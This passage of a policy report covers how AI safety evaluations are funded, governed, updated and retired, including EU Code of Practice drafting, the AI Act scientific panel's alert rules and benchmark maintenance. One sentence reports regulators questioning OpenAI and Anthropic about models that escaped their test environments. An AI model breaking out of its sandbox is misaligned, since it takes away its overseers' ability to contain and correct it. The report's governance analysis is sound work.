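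METR has a wider range of donors and refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. It seems to have tightened the rule on employees, because Barnes described an earlier policy that let them give if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of METR's funding.

A publicly funded institute can produce results quickly once it exists. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Getting the money takes much longer. The Institute for Progress points out that the White House prepared its 2027 funding request for CAISI before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the request does not reflect what those models can do.

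That request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). But it would also cut total funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House of Representatives proposed slightly less than that. Because CAISI's budget would grow while total laboratory funding fell, every other laboratory would have a reason to seek some of CAISI's money.

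The think tank suggests adding private money through a new NIST foundation that could accept gifts from industry and charities. These gifts could pay for fellowships and other extras with little risk. Using them to pay for the tests themselves would bring back the influence that public funding is meant to remove, unless the foundation kept developers' money out of any work on their models.

Insurers would have good reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But if a policy pays out at most $100 million, an attack that causes $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $100 million. Insurers might therefore pay for tests of common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but have little reason to pay for tests of the disasters that worry governments most.

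The Federation of American Scientists wants to use research centres for the American cybersecurity benchmark. These centres could start quickly because they already have defence contracts and technical staff. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, a federal scheme for checking cloud services. It suits classified work on a few models better than public evaluation, because the centres' sponsors would have a strong say in what the centres published.

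A levy on developers is the best way to fund routine testing. Developers create the need for the tests and can afford them, and because payment is compulsory, they can't withdraw funding when they dislike a result. Publicly traded companies in the United States already pay a similar fee to fund the board that inspects their auditors. A levy of 0.1% on combined revenue of $30 billion would raise the $30 million in the example.

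The levy's design would matter as much as its size. It should be a share of each developer's revenue, because a fee for each test would reward developers for having fewer tests and evaluators for running more. An independent board should choose the evaluators and keep a reserve for a sudden release or an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawmakers would still need to pass the levy, which could take years, and public budgets and donations would have to pay for the work until then. After that, donors could still fund new kinds of test that a cautious board might reject.

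## How officials can consult evaluators and keep tests current

Even an evaluator with secure funding can choose the wrong test. If a law named a particular test of virus knowledge today, developers would have to keep running it long after its scores stopped being useful. Officials rarely have the expertise to recognize when a test is out of date, so they need to consult the people who build and run tests.

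Those people can help with several decisions. A biologist may notice a missing risk, for example that the virus test covers growing cells but not obtaining materials. Researchers who have run laboratory trials can judge whether the models with the highest scores help beginners most. Evaluators can estimate what a score of 87% means in practice, which an official needs to know before setting a threshold. How much danger to accept is still a political choice. Evaluators who test every new model will probably be the first to see that a test needs replacing.

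### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

About 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states, took part in drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. At the groups' meetings in November 2024, participants could question the chairs and answer polls. The chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft, and developers had their own workshops. The chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025, took comments until the end of that month, and finished the Code in July.

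Participants disagreed about how much outside assessment the Code should require. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft had considerably weaker safeguards than the first, covering a narrower range of risks and apparently giving whistleblowers less protection. But it welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. Industry lobbied against giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. The final Code still generally requires outside testing and free access for some evaluators.

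Groups concerned with other harms got less from the consultation. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, objected that the third draft had moved threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent into an appendix of voluntary measures. None of these is among the four risks that the final Code always requires companies to assess. The consultation had found risks that these groups considered missing, but the chairs didn't have to include them. The chairs could at least have been required to publish their reasons for rejecting a proposal. The AI Office did something similar after its July 2026 workshop by answering experts' comments in writing.

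### The network of evaluators

While the chairs were drafting the Code, the AI Office began to build a network of evaluators. The network grew out of a December 2024 workshop with more than 70 organisations and brings together research institutions, businesses and public bodies to improve testing methods, according to the European Commission. Members are people and organisations that attended that workshop or another in April 2025 and agreed to join. Membership therefore shows interest, but not skill or independence. This way of choosing members also favours organisations that were already active then. When the AI Office invited applications for the July 2026 workshop, members who worked on the topic only had to mention their membership, while everyone else had to demonstrate their experience, according to the Commission's call.

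The network's role was still informal in March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the network might also supply a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers for companies and the Commission to hire. Members would then help define what makes a good evaluation and also be paid to carry out evaluations.

The AI Office is using a better method for its January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. According to the European Commission, it has asked for written proposals and will combine them into one document for participants to comment on before they meet. A group that doesn't get a place at the workshop may still have its ideas included in the document.

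### A panel that can issue alerts

The scientific panel has more formal powers. It advises the AI Office on how to classify and test models, including with benchmarks, and can alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before it could start enforcing developers' duties (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most members work in academia, and all serve renewable two-year terms.

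The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how many members have to agree before the panel can act:

| What the panel wants | Support needed among 60 members | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside groups | 3 members | The Chair can ask the panel's secretariat to organise it |
| Documents from a developer | 20 members, at the request of the member leading the task | The AI Office decides, and must give reasons if it refuses |
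| A formal alert about a model | 31 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act or close the alert |

The two weeks begin only when the AI Office has all the information it wants. The regulation doesn't require the office to explain why it closes an alert, although the office must explain a refusal to request documents. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but this requirement doesn't mention alerts. If 31 experts warned that a model was dangerous and the AI Office disagreed, the public might never find out. A duty to publish a short explanation, with sensitive details removed, would fix this.

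Members are also paid only for tasks the AI Office requests. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but apparently wouldn't be paid for it, even though an independent warning is most valuable when the AI Office hasn't thought to ask for one.

After meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, the panel contributed to enforcement by supplying questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on particular risks.

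The classified American benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has no panel of outside experts like the EU's, so an expert who suspected that the threshold was too high would have no formal way to make officials reconsider it. Outsiders can work with secrets. Members of the EU's panel sign confidentiality declarations, and those assigned to a task can see a developer's confidential documents. The American agencies could also hold a public consultation on which hacking skills matter most without revealing any test questions.

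### The life of a test

An official test should go through six steps, and officials can consult evaluators at each of them:

1. Someone proposes the test and writes down what it should measure, which decision it will inform and what would be a reason to retire it.
2. Several evaluators try it out on different models, and on people, before any legal duty depends on the scores.
3. Officials decide what to publish. They can reveal the purpose, topics and grading method while keeping the questions secret.
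4. Whoever maintains the test numbers each version and records every change.
5. Evaluators watch for leaked questions, wrong answers and scores that bunch together. They also check the scores against evidence from real use.
6. Officials retire all or part of the test, name a replacement and explain how to interpret the old results.

A badly run pilot can bias a test. Suppose two models are equally good, and each solves a different, random half of the draft questions. If the designers keep only the questions the first model fails, that model will score 0% on the finished test and the second about 50%. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam for selecting questions that five particular models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model.

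Test makers have often neglected to maintain their benchmarks or retire them properly. In *BetterBench*, the study behind Stanford's brief on benchmark quality, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) expected test makers to check regularly that the code still works, provide a way to report faults, name a contact person, and announce a benchmark's retirement if they have stopped maintaining it. Most of the 24 benchmarks in the study had results that others could not easily replicate, so an official who inherited one might be unable to tell whether it still worked.

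Maintenance of some benchmarks has since improved. Epoch AI labelled its corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier "v2", and OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for two faulty programming benchmarks. But both organisations acted voluntarily, and a test with legal consequences needs someone whose job is to maintain it.

A new version also needs a new threshold. Suppose the danger threshold on version 1 of the virus test is 87%, and several models take both versions. A model that scored 85% on version 1 scores 58% on version 2, and a model that scored 90% scores 66%. Since 87% is two-fifths of the way from 85% to 90%, the matching threshold on version 2 is about 61%:

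58 + 0.4 × (66 − 58) = 61.2

Without this conversion, a model could drop below the threshold because the questions had become harder. The method works only if both versions of the test measure the same ability, and the converted threshold includes the margin of error from each.

### When to retire a test

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to retire a benchmark. The table applies them to the invented virus test:

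| Reason | What it might look like | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Every leading model scores 99% | Not specified |
| Contamination | Some of the answers are in training data | Replace the leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | The right answer is "unsafe" 90% of the time, so a model that always gives it scores 90% | Rebalance the questions |
| Wrong answers in the key | Experts dispute many of the answers | Correct a few errors; retire the affected part if there are many |
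| Obsolete task | The questions cover a method that laboratories no longer use | Retire it completely |
| Outdated assumptions | The test treats models as advisers, but agents can now order materials themselves | Retire it completely |
| Changed meanings | Scientists now define "high-risk virus" differently | Not specified |

San Joaquin and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of the virology questions examined in MMLU contained errors, compared with 6.49% of questions across the whole benchmark.

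They set no numerical limits for any of these reasons and prefer to let precedents build up, as in case law. That's sensible, because the right response depends on how officials use the test, and a saturated test can still mark a threshold for danger. A formula such as the saturation index could prompt a review, but shouldn't determine its outcome.

San Joaquin and colleagues want the AI Office to keep a public list of retired tests for dangerous abilities. For each test, the office would publish its reasons, a timetable, an alternative and advice on old results. It would then notify national authorities and affected developers. Anyone who disagreed could appeal, and a board of independent experts would make the process more accountable. In one of their invented cases, a safety institute urgently retires a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. The university group that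 wrote the test appeals, adds new compounds and data sources, and gets the improved version listed as the replacement.

A sample report retiring SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, shows how quickly a replacement can fail. The faults it describes are real, but the timetable is fictional. It announces the retirement in May 2025 and gives users until November to switch. The replacement it recommends is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI itself stopped reporting in 2026. A retirement notice should therefore include a date for reviewing the replacement.

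One of their recommendations goes too far. They suggest keeping models off the market if developers tested them on retired benchmarks, to speed up the switch to new ones. But a developer who runs an old test as well as a new one has provided extra evidence and shouldn't be penalized for it. It would be enough to stop counting the old test towards the developer's legal duties.

### A rule and its annex

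Lawmakers can avoid rewriting a law each time a test wears out if the law names what a developer has to demonstrate and an annex lists the current tests. A rule about viruses might look like this:

A rule could require developers to show, before releasing a model, that it would not make it much easier for a beginner to produce a dangerous virus. An annex, valid until 30 June 2027, could then require them to report the model's score without safeguards on version 2 of the virus test, along with the results of a recent laboratory trial. The annex could also accept other evidence if an independent evaluator confirms that it is at least as good.

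Elected legislators would decide how much danger to accept, and officials could change only how to measure it. Passing the listed tests should not be a complete defence, because if it were, developers would have little reason to look for dangers the tests miss.

The AI Act already requires developers to use tests that reflect "the state of the art", but it doesn't list approved ones. A binding list would probably require a delegated act, which is slow to adopt. The AI Office could publish advice much sooner, although developers wouldn't have to follow it.

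The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already interprets another part of the Code, the commitment about who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and provides a checklist without changing the Code's text. Evaluators can help too, as METR (2025) did by putting a template for a safety framework in the public domain. The template updates an earlier version based on the Code's third draft. A similar guide to the Code's phrase "appropriate access" would help evaluators and developers agree on terms before a launch.

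### Secret and rolling question banks

Officials can make a test last longer by hiding its questions and replacing some of them regularly. Wohnig and colleagues propose a system called PeerBench, in which many "validators" write private tests and check one another's work. A typical round lasts about a month:

1. Each validator writes a test and publishes its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the questions.
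2. The validator tests the models and publishes a hash of their answers too.
3. A public lottery selects some of the questions for publication. Other validators compare them with the hash and run them again.
4. At the end of the round, the validators publish everything and never use those questions again.

Validators put down a deposit that they can lose if they cheat, and those with a better record have more influence on the final scores. Only models released before the validators wrote the questions can take part, so the questions cannot have been in the models' training data.

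The hashes prevent validators from changing questions after seeing the results, but they don't prove that the questions were good or that no validator secretly gave them to a developer before the test. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against training on the test depends on the validator's honesty. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer also receives every question during the test. This is a serious problem only if an official wants to reuse the questions for the next model.

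PeerBench makes up for keeping its tests secret by publishing everything later, but the most sensitive tests can't be published even then. A good question about making a virus more dangerous may still be hazardous after the test is retired. For such tests, the public has to trust whoever holds the questions to write them well, grade the answers fairly and keep the questions from developers.

Outsiders can still make some checks. Wohnig and colleagues suggest appointing a board with rotating members from several institutions and publishing statistics on the questions' topics and difficulty. Officials could also show a random sample of questions to cleared experts. If 10 of 200 questions are faulty, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one faulty question.

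Renewal is also expensive. Replacing a quarter of a 1,000-question bank every three months takes 1,000 new questions a year. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing body such as NIST or MLCommons could run the system, with modest fees from developers and public money to help academics take part. They have built a prototype but leave the design of a fair scoring system to future work.

### What crash tests can teach

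Euro NCAP, backed by European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers complained at first that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has tightened its tests repeatedly since then, and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. The Fiat Punto, for example, earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005 and no stars at all in 2017, though the car had changed little.

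Euro NCAP's safety ratings are separate from the legal minimum, so a car that loses its stars is still legal to sell. AI regulators could do the same by keeping a stable minimum in law and letting an independent body publish ratings based on criteria that get stricter every year. Developers would know what the law required, and customers could still see which models were safer.

The comparison with crash tests fails in several ways, though. A crash test recreates much of what happens in a real crash, whereas a quiz on viruses measures only part of what an attacker would need. Euro NCAP can publish its methods in detail because a carmaker that designs for the test usually makes the car safer in similar crashes, but a developer that trains a model on the test questions may raise only the score. Car designs also last for years, while AI developers often replace their best models within months.

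Car buyers have a personal reason to want a safe car, but the victims of a cyberattack are rarely the people who chose the AI model used in it. Euro NCAP deals with a similar problem by including pedestrian protection in a car's overall rating. A rating for AI models could likewise include harm to people who don't use them.

### Conflicts, costs and legal certainty

An evaluator who advises officials to retire a test might also sell its replacement. The advice could still be right, and excluding everyone who sells evaluations would rule out many of the people who understand them. Officials could let these evaluators present evidence but leave the decision to people who would not profit from it.

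The scientific panel's rules partly protect against conflicts of interest. Members may not work for AI developers or have contracts with them that could affect the members' independence, and they must publicly declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family. But the ban doesn't expressly cover contracts between a member's employer and a developer. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it could keep members off work that affects their employers.

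The EU also has an Advisory Forum for businesses, civil society and academics. Uuk reports that in November 2026 its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. Having two co-chairs makes it harder for one side to control the agenda, though it doesn't remove anyone's conflict of interest.

Small organisations and people affected by AI often can't afford to take part. The Code went through three drafts in about four months. A large company could have lawyers read each one, but a children's charity might have had to take someone off other work to do so. The Commission can pay panel members' travel costs, but a parent whose child has been harmed by a chatbot needs other help. Officials could pay such people for their time, ask them a few questions in plain language, or visit the groups that represent them. The panel's public hearings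 would be another way to include them. San Joaquin and colleagues also want affected communities to help assess whether a test is still suitable.

Frequent changes make it hard for developers to plan, since they may spend months preparing a model for a test that officials then replace. A fixed calendar would help. Officials could revise the annex every six months, announce changes three months ahead, and make immediate changes only for serious faults, such as a leaked answer key. Developers could report results on both versions during the changeover.

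The Commission shouldn't fine a developer for using a version of a test that was correct at the time but has since been replaced. But if the new version shows that an older model is dangerous, the Commission should still be able to demand safeguards or restrict the model's sale.
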